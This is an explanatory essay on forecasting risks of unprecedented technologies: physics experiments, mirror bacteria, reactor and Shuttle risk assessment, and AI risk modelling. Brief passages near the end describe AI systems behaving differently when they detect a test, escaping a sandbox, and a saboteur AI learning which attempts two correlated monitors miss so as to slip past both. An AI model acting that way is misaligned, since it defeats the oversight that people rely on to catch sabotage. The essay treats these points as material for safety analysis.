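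The calculation compares how fast the burning region gains energy with how fast it loses it, since the reaction spreads only if the gain is faster. In extremely hot air, the gain comes from fusing nitrogen. The main loss comes from electrons, which pick up energy from the nuclei and radiate it when they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out.

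Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst case. They supposed that two nuclei react whenever they touch and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a generous figure. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and near 10 MeV (about 100 billion degrees) the losses were only about twice the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then considering. In such a large volume of air, the escaping light would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

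The argument is strong because the calculation covers air at any temperature, and any weapon, whatever its design, can only heat the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way than they had modelled, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Physicists at the Livermore laboratory returned to the question in 1979 and ruled out a spreading explosion in either the air or the oceans. The oceans would burn only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and a bomb of 20 million megatons ignited them.

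The energy calculation shows that the air won't burn if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't give the probability that they hold. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

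### Cosmic rays and colliders

Physicists faced a harder case in 1999, when the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that its collisions might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing a third kind of quark as well as the two found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter, and might eventually convert the whole Earth. Theory suggested that several of these steps were unlikely, but predictions about strange matter varied widely, so physicists looked for an argument that relied less on theory.

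One argument for the safety of colliders relies on cosmic rays, natural particles that have been striking the Moon at enormous energies for 4.5 billion years. If a billion times as many collisions have occurred naturally as a collider will produce, without a disaster, the collider's risk is probably not much more than one in a billion. The argument assumes only that the natural collisions are similar enough to the artificial ones, so it needs no theory of strangelets.

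Cosmic rays that hit stationary targets are an imperfect test of collider safety, because whatever they make flies onwards at high speed and may do nothing. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave their products almost at rest, with plenty of time to react. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and destroy them, so astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The group used this argument to derive an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance that RHIC would rapidly destroy the Earth during its ten-year life.

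The CERN group called this limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. The CERN group had also written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at 2 in a billion per year the limit reaches 100% over that time and so excludes nothing. A separate group of physicists, whose review Brookhaven used, had at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a "comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected.

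Kent also compared these limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which treated a risk of killing about five people as unacceptable if it was above one in a million per year. For a risk of killing 6 billion people, the same standard scales to a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a million billion. This assumes that a death counts the same whether it happens alone or with billions of others. It also ignores future generations, and counting them would make the limit stricter.

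Kent stressed that an upper limit isn't an estimate. If the accepted physics is right, the true risk from strangelets is zero, and 120 deaths is the highest figure consistent with the astronomical evidence. An official relying on that evidence alone should still ask whether the experiment would be acceptable if the risk were as high as the limit. RHIC would not have been acceptable at that level of risk, so the case for its safety also had to depend on the theoretical arguments that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

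The theory behind a safety forecast can also change. The physicist Frank Wilczek argued that colliders of the time could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts. By the time CERN was preparing its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), physicists took the possibility seriously. Most expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed such evaporation.

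Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave three arguments that black holes made by the collider would not endanger the Earth, each covering the case where the previous one fails. First, several different theories predict that the black holes would decay rapidly. Second, if black holes don't decay, those made by cosmic rays should usually carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. The collider could therefore be dangerous only if black holes fail to evaporate yet lose their charge, a combination that looks inconsistent with known physics. Third, even if black holes do both, in some versions of the theory they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime. In the other versions, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense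 stars, such as white dwarfs, that astronomers know to be very old.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference about probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure this small must be the chance of disaster calculated on the assumption that the argument behind it is right. The argument could be wrong, and nobody is reliable enough to make the chance of error that small.

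Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either with the argument sound or with it unsound, so its probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first, which yields:

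P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose that it is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Even if the physicists improved their calculation and reported a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. If a report puts the chance of harm at 10%, a small chance of error leaves it at about 10%.

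The chance that an argument is flawed is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues start with retractions of biomedical papers. About 6 in 100,000 are retracted, but a statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also consider the number of steps in an argument. The CERN group's strangelet argument has about thirty, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step makes the chance of at least one error about 0.3%.

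These figures are rough, because medical papers are a distant reference class for particle physics and a flawed paper can still have a true conclusion, as happened with RHIC. It had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They repaired the argument using estimates of when planets form, and obtained a limit of less than one in a trillion per year, which was stricter than the CERN group's.

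P(X|not A) is even harder to estimate. It is the probability of disaster, judged from whatever else is known, if the safety argument turns out to be worthless. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to put this below 0.15% for the LHC without a substantive argument. That seems too pessimistic for strangelets. To be dangerous, they would have to exist, be stable, carry a negative charge and come out of the collider, and losing the cosmic-ray argument makes none of these more likely. However, a mistake in the underlying physics could affect several of these conditions together. The choice of number matters a great deal, because a reader who puts P(X|not A) at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand gets almost exactly the risk in the original report.

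Such numbers are bound to be contested, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how public bodies assess extreme risks, defends using rough expert probabilities when a choice can't be avoided. The correction also shows that once the reported risk is tiny, a second argument that doesn't depend on the first helps far more than another decimal place. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. A 1 in 1,000 chance that they share a mistaken assumption raises that to at least 1 in 1,000. Giddings and Mangano's layers of argument are valuable because one may hold if another fails, though all of them use some of the same physics.

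### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which produces the fusion fuel tritium when a neutron hits it, and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But lithium-7 also produces tritium when hit by the very fast neutrons of a thermonuclear explosion, and Ord and colleagues attribute most of the energy to this neglected reaction. They class the mistake as a failure of the model rather than the theory, because nuclear physics allowed for the reaction and the designers left it out. A theory can also fail, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20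 to 40 million years old, because nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats it.

Bravo's yield was about two to four times the prediction, an error at least as large as the narrowest margin in the ignition calculation. The two calculations came from the same laboratory within eight years of each other, but they handled unknown reaction rates differently. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the highest rate they thought possible, while the Bravo designers in effect assumed that lithium-7 would not react. Theory supports a safety forecast much better when forecasters assume the worst value they think possible for each unknown than when they use a best guess.

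### Mirror-image bacteria

Theory can also justify a warning about something nobody has built. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life builds DNA from right-handed components and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each such molecule. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) summarized a long technical report on what might happen if someone made one. The 38 authors thought that was at least a decade away. Some of them had long hoped to create mirror life, and most had at first doubted that it posed a serious danger, so it is hard to accuse them of setting out to find one.

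Their argument is a chain, and the evidence is better for some links than for others.

| Step | Evidence | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a mirror bacterium | Chemists already make large mirror proteins and long mirror DNA strands | Nobody has yet assembled a living cell of either kind from non-living parts |
| It grows outside the laboratory | Ordinary *E. coli* grows on food that has no handedness, so its mirror image should too | Whether it finds enough such food among faster-growing rivals |
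| Viruses and predators fail to control it | Mirror DNA was still readable after a year in pond water, against a day for ordinary DNA | How well predators could digest whole mirror cells |
| It enters animals and people | Ordinary bacteria often cross damaged skin and the lining of the gut | How fast it would grow once inside |
| Immune systems fail to clear it | Mirror proteins resist being cut up and don't reliably trigger antibodies | How the remaining defences would cope with a whole cell |
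| It spreads widely and irreversibly | Analogy with invasive species | How far and how fast |

The second step is strong because the laws of chemistry are, for all practical purposes, the same for mirror-image molecules. A mirror *E. coli* in a mirror broth must therefore behave like an ordinary one in an ordinary broth. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, point out that this also allows indirect tests. To learn how mirror bacteria would cope with the food in our world, researchers can give mirror-image food to ordinary bacteria. Forecasters of most unbuilt technologies have no existing system that must behave in the same way as the one they are studying.

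This approach works less well for the immune system, which nobody can build in mirror form. Cooper and Sweere rely partly on an analogy with people born with immune defects. Two such disorders kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, though each disables fewer mechanisms than a mirror infection probably would. But the severity of a mirror infection would depend heavily on whether the defences work in parallel, so that those still functioning could partly make up for the others, or in series, so that one failure could disable the whole response.

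Critics have focused on this link. The chemist David Perrin thought the article exaggerated the danger, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). He wanted more on what the immune system can do, the complex machinery bacteria need to cause disease, and the many drugs available. Cooper and Sweere agree that a mirror bacterium would lack working tools for invading tissue, but argue that it could kill by growing unchecked. They also expect some existing antibiotics to work. However, antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to clear the remaining bacteria, so every patient might respond like someone with a severe immune deficiency.

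Experimental evidence on immunity to mirror molecules is limited. *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens* (Stamper, 2026) notes that most of the data come from older studies whose samples may have contained ordinary amino acids. These studies generally found weak antibody responses or none, and contamination may explain some of the weak ones. *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life* (Wang, 2026) describes preliminary work in which mice made antibodies against mirror peptides attached to other molecules, but nobody has shown that these antibodies protect. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) cites a similar vaccine against the anthrax bacterium, whose natural coat is made of a mirror amino acid. It concludes that the immune system is "not completely defenseless" and that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

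Experts outside the original group are less sure. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (University of Kent, 2025) reports a workshop poll of 125 biosafety officers, scientists, policy staff and others, in which 34% called creating mirror life very or extremely risky, but 36% answered "don't know". A participant quoted in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a US National Academies workshop, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. Slides from the same workshop trace most of the proposed hazards to two suppositions, that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognize it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the 2024 group, requested that workshop, sponsored the session at which Stamper and Wang spoke, and employs Sweere. The findings are therefore not independent checks on the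 original warning, though they could still be right.

The objections have weakened the case for predicting a catastrophe more than the case for the warning. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they "cannot rule out" widespread lethal infections, which requires only that every step leading to them could happen. To forecast safety instead, a critic would have to show that at least one step reliably fails for every kind of bacterium that someone might choose to mirror. None of the critics has done that. Adamala and colleagues also see few benefits that scientists couldn't get in other ways, so we would lose little by banning the creation of mirror bacteria, even if the danger turned out to be small.

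### Is there a comparable theory for AI?

No existing theory lets anyone calculate a future AI system's behavior as physicists calculated the behavior of hot air. The UN panel acknowledged this gap when it stated that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will obey instructions. Mathematics provides some guarantees about AI, but they are too narrow for a safety forecast.

Statistical theory can limit how far a system's true failure rate is likely to exceed the rate observed in tests. Suppose a developer tests a system on 10,000 tasks drawn at random from those it will face in use. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, there is at most a 5% chance that the true failure rate is more than about 1.2 percentage points above the observed one. This holds for any system, including ones nobody has designed yet, but the developer cannot calculate this bound until the system exists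 and has been tested. The guarantee also fails if the real tasks differ from the test tasks or if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. Finally, a margin of 1.2 points is useless for ruling out a disaster that must not happen even once.

Formal verification offers another kind of guarantee, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. For a small image classifier, researchers can prove that changing a picture by less than a given amount will not alter the answer. They can do this because "less than a given amount" has an exact definition, but nobody has one for "will not help anyone build a weapon" or "will not deceive its operators". Navaie's point about the practically unlimited inputs of general-purpose systems also applies here.

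Pessimists sometimes appeal to theory as well, citing Rice's theorem (1953). It implies that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever do some specified thing. This doesn't show that safe AI is impossible, because engineers need only one program that they can prove things about. But they will probably have to design that program with the proof in mind, which is not how companies make today's large models.

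The nearest counterpart to the mirror-life warning is Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about superintelligence. Researchers can test some of its steps on existing systems, for example by looking for agents that pursue goals nobody intended. But neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor the optimists have a law, comparable to mirror symmetry, for working out which features of today's systems must carry over to much more capable ones.

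Theory may be more useful if forecasters reason about a system's surroundings instead of the system itself, as in the ignition calculation. A program on a computer with no connection to the outside world can't send a file to another continent, however clever it is. Engineers can also prove that the software controlling an agent's permissions enforces its rules. Claims like these can cover AI systems that don't exist yet, because they don't depend on the system's goals or reasoning.

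Such proofs depend on the computer matching its description and on people following the rules, so the correction for flawed arguments matters a great deal here. Suppose that a proof gives zero probability of escape, but there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is false in practice, in which case a capable agent would cause serious harm 10% of the time. The risk is then one in a thousand, and improving the proof will not lower it. The 1% is an invented figure and may be too low, given the neglected cybersecurity behind the Hugging Face breach. Collider physicists could also point to billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions in case their theory was wrong, but there is no comparable natural evidence for AI.

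## Probabilities built up from components

Engineers estimating the chance of a meltdown in a new type of nuclear reactor have no past meltdowns of that type to count, but its pumps and valves often resemble ones that have failed many times elsewhere. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the failure rates of such parts to estimate how likely the whole machine is to fail. NASA (2016) describes PRA as a way to find out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

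### From a pump to a power station

The analyst starts by listing *initiating events* that disturb normal operation, such as a loss of outside electricity. An *event tree* follows each one forwards and branches wherever a safety system or a person could succeed or fail. The probability at a branch often comes from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

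Imagine a reactor with two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. A pump fails if its motor burns out, its valve sticks or its start signal never arrives. If these faults occur in 4, 5 and 1 of every 10,000 demands, the analyst adds them and gets a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. (Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.) Cooling is lost only if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 and gets one in a million. This number then goes into the event tree, which has two paths to a core melt in this example:

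| Initiating event | How often | Both pumps fail | Crew can't restore cooling in time | Core melts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | Once in 10 years | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 million years |
| Large pipe break | Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 | Certain | Once in a billion years |

The analyst multiplies along each row and then adds the rows, which gives one core melt in about 91 million years.

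This is far too optimistic if the pumps can fail together. The same mechanic may have fitted both with the wrong part, or a flood may drown both. Suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a shared cause that disables the pair. The chance that both fail is then:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in a million. Both paths involve the pumps failing, so the estimated rate of core melt becomes about once in 1.8 million years. Adding a third identical pump would have made the original figure a thousand times lower, but it hardly helps if the shared cause disables all three.

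The 5% is also much harder to measure than the 1 in 1,000. An operator who tests the pair 10,000 times should see about ten failures of each pump, but will more likely than not see no joint failure.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the first large study of this kind. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed the study, which examined two American reactors. By the time his team finished in October 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as regulator. The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In its press release, the NRC claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

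After a congressman complained about the study's executive summary, the NRC asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The committee reported in September 1978 that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were generally "greatly understated". The data were often inadequate, and Rasmussen's team had been unable to quantify failures with a shared cause. The committee also found that the summary didn't adequately convey how uncertain the estimates were or how bad an accident could be.

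In January 1979 the NRC (1979) accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA, and told its staff they could use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not to estimate absolute failure probabilities without adequate data. The distinction is sensible because an error that affects two designs equally does not change which one is safer.

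The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, had also reviewed the study and generally agreed with the Lewis committee. It disagreed on two points, one of which was how cautious the study's numbers were. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the numbers were more likely too pessimistic than too optimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

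Two months after the NRC's statement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The agency's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, points out that Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. The fault trees had been a good guide to where reactors were weak, even if the overall risk estimate was unreliable.

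### What the accident record shows

By March 2011, when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 14,400 reactor-years, about 3,600 of them in the United States. How accurate the estimate of one in 20,000 appears depends on what one counts.

| Events up to and including Fukushima | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Melted cores worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 2,900 |
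| Accidents worldwide, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 4,800 |
| The same, plus partial melts at Fermi 1 (1966) and Saint-Laurent (1969 and 1980) | 6 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Three Mile Island alone, against American reactor-years | 1 | 1 in 3,600 |

On these counts, core melts have been about four to eight times as frequent as the study estimated, but this is weaker evidence against the study than it appears. Three accidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and they are statistically compatible with rates from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 23,000. Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet design, quite unlike the two reactors that Rasmussen's team analysed. For American reactors alone, an estimate of 1 in 20,000 implies about a one in six chance of at least one melt by 2011, so a single melt was not very surprising.

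Whether to count three accidents or five melted cores depends on the purpose. Someone who lives next to a reactor wants to know how often a given core melts and should count all five, while a government planning for emergencies should count Fukushima once. The five meltdowns were not independent, because one tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors at once, which is the two-pump problem across a whole site.

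### The Space Shuttle

NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault-tree methods by 1971, but the managers of the Space Shuttle preferred engineering judgement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA told the public when the Shuttle first flew in April 1981 that it was as safe as a Boeing 747. In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch and killed its crew of seven.

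In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. A chance of 1 in 100,000 would mean that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Failure data already existed for solid-fuel rockets, and each Shuttle had two. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that the record came from uncrewed rockets, but their claim that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" assumed what it was meant to prove.

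Feynman made a similar calculation for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would include at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds a mission, that is a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Engineers at the NASA centre responsible for the engines estimated 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management 1 in 100,000.

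The Shuttle's engines were hard to assess partly because of how NASA had developed them. Makers of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then the parts and finally the whole engine. NASA designed and assembled its engine all at once, with little preliminary study of the components, so analysts had less evidence to work from.

A failure rate also applies only while a part works as its designers intended. *Challenger* was lost when a rubber seal in a rocket joint failed. Hot gas had eroded such seals on earlier flights, but officials had argued that the erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, which gave a "safety factor" of three. Feynman replied that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. Since nobody understood why they did, nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

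NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia* (2003), or about one per 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' figure had been right.

NASA later used a full PRA and 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at each stage of the Shuttle program. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had addressed its main causes. The risk fell in steps after accidents revealed those causes, by almost a factor of ten overall. A press report reproduced by collectSPACE gives NASA's figures as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Orr (2015), writing about errors in the Shuttle's software, cites Hamlin's paper for a figure of 1 in 12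 on the first flight. At 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss would have been only about 7%, so either NASA was lucky or these estimates are somewhat too high.

Even the engineers' estimate was probably too optimistic for the early flights. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have usually failed much more often at first than PRA predicted. Analysts typically model a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have exposed most of its design faults. A forecast for an unbuilt machine needs an extra allowance for faults not yet found, best estimated from the early records of other new machines.

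### Certifying a reactor before anyone builds it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can certify a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. The certificate is a regulation, so it gives legal force to a forecast of the design's safety. It settles most safety questions about the design, and opponents of a particular power station cannot easily reopen them.

In 2002, Westinghouse asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify the AP1000, a reactor whose emergency cooling relies on gravity and other passive forces instead of powered pumps. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* (2005) records that the staff's 2003 draft review contained more than 170 open items and that the staff issued the last part of their evaluation in December 2005. The NRC certified the design the next month and an amended version in 2011.

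An applicant for certification of a reactor design must supply a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the design, and a company that wants to build the reactor must add one for its particular plant. To be certified, the design must also comply with the engineering regulations of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however low the risk estimated in its PRA. In its chapter on *Severe Accidents*, the NRC attributes "adequate protection" of the public to this compliance.

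In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, Westinghouse sorted the events that could start an accident into 26 categories and traced 791 sequences from them to core damage. These sequences broke down into about 19,000 combinations of component and operator failures. Their combined estimated frequency was 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or one damaged core in about 4 million years of operation. The largest contribution, 29%, came from a break in one emergency cooling line after which the other line failed to deliver water. Westinghouse also listed the six component failures that would reduce the risk most if eliminated. Five were shared-cause failures, such as several valves of the same type failing to open.

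The figure of one in 4 million covers only events that begin inside the plant while it is generating power. It leaves out earthquakes, fires, floods and periods of shutdown, though Westinghouse reported that separate analyses of fire and flood found little risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised reactor risk assessments for assuming that workers make far fewer mistakes than they do. This criticism applies less to the AP1000 than to older reactors, because Westinghouse calculated that the AP1000 would meet the NRC's safety goal even if operators did nothing to help.

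Four AP1000s entered service in China in 2018 and early 2019, and two in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025 the six had run for a little over 30 reactor-years without core damage. This is almost no evidence for the forecast, because even if core damage occurred once per 1,000 reactor-years, 4,000 times as often as Westinghouse calculated, there would still have been about a 97% chance of seeing none in that time.

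The NRC didn't need to believe the exact figure, however. Its goal is a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year, and the estimate is about 400 times lower. Even if the analysis were as far off as the Reactor Safety Study appears to have been, the AP1000 would still be well within the goal. The margin matters more than the precise number, especially as a small chance that the analysis is flawed could easily outweigh a calculated risk of one in 4 million.

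### Splitting AI risks into steps

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit organisation, adapted these methods to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, described the general approach, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They calculated the expected yearly damage from each as a product:

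damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI made each of the four factors 50% larger, for example, the damage would rise about fivefold.

To estimate the chance of success, the model splits an attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. A ransomware gang, for example, has to get into a network, run its software, move to other machines and so on. The gang must succeed at every stage, so the model multiplies the probabilities. Where a stage can be completed in several ways, the model combines them as a fault tree does, and the whole model is in effect a fault tree that treats a successful attack as the failure.

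The researchers estimated the probabilities for attacks without AI from case studies and data from police, government agencies and security firms, and a specialist reviewed each model. To test the review process, they planted three false probabilities among the twelve that one specialist checked, and he objected to all three. This shows he could spot a bad number, but not that the other nine were accurate.

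No comparable data exist for the effect of AI, so the researchers asked people to infer it from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They asked, for example, how likely the gang would be to succeed at this stage if an AI could solve every hacking task up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered such questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. Where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

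| Part of the model | Evidence available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers and attempts | Reports from police and security firms | Criminals don't publish their activities |
| Success at each stage without AI | Case studies and some statistics | Few records of failed attacks |
| Damage per attack | Ransom payments and recovery costs | Sources disagree widely, and victims hide losses |
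| Effect of AI on any of these | Benchmark scores and expert judgement | No direct failure data |
| Attacks of an entirely new kind | None | No past rate to start from |

The last row is a problem for the arithmetic as well as the data. If amateurs have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the past rate is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. Loss of control is even harder to estimate because such scenarios are unprecedented by definition, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges. Estimates for them have to rely heavily on judgement.

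Shared causes matter here too. Suppose an attack has five stages and each succeeds half the time. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time, but if one weakness in the target decides all five, it succeeds 50% of the time. The SaferAI models capture part of this effect, since experts estimate each stage assuming the previous one succeeded. But the models don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Murray co-wrote the paper, so this is partly self-criticism.

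Some of the results look like side effects of the method. In the espionage scenario, the best AI of autumn 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder elite hackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed rare, very costly attacks from the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and recommend the models for comparisons, much as the NRC did in 1979.

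The missing scenarios are a more serious problem for a safety forecast than the rough numbers. Analysts can add a "leak" term to a model for routes they left out, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the risk. A safety forecast needs an upper bound, although a lower bound is enough for a warning.

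These models can at least be improved, because some of their predictions can be checked. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from ransomware and losses stay flat, it will have to be revised.

Developers could also collect failure data on their own safeguards, which are AI's closest equivalent to backup pumps. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 1% of another AI's attempts to sabotage its work. If they err independently, both miss 1 attempt in 10,000. But two monitors built on the same underlying model will tend to miss the same attempts, and a capable saboteur might work out which attempts those are and make only those. It would then get past both monitors far more often than failure rates from random tests would suggest. Reactor engineers rarely face this difficulty, since usually no one is trying to make both pumps fail at once.

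## Testing the systems that exist

Failure rates like those in a component analysis usually come from running something many times and counting the failures. Developers can test an AI model this way too, but only one they already have. A forecast about the next model therefore requires two inferences. The first is from the test results to how the same model will behave in everyday use, and statistics helps a good deal with this. The second is from that model to its successor, where statistics helps very little.

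### The rule of three

Imagine a system that fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, whatever happened on other occasions. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a run would have been surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the largest p that remains plausible satisfies:

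(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

A developer whose model passes 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1 in 1,000. If people use the product a billion times a day, that rate would mean a million failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer can't tell from 3,000 clean trials. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

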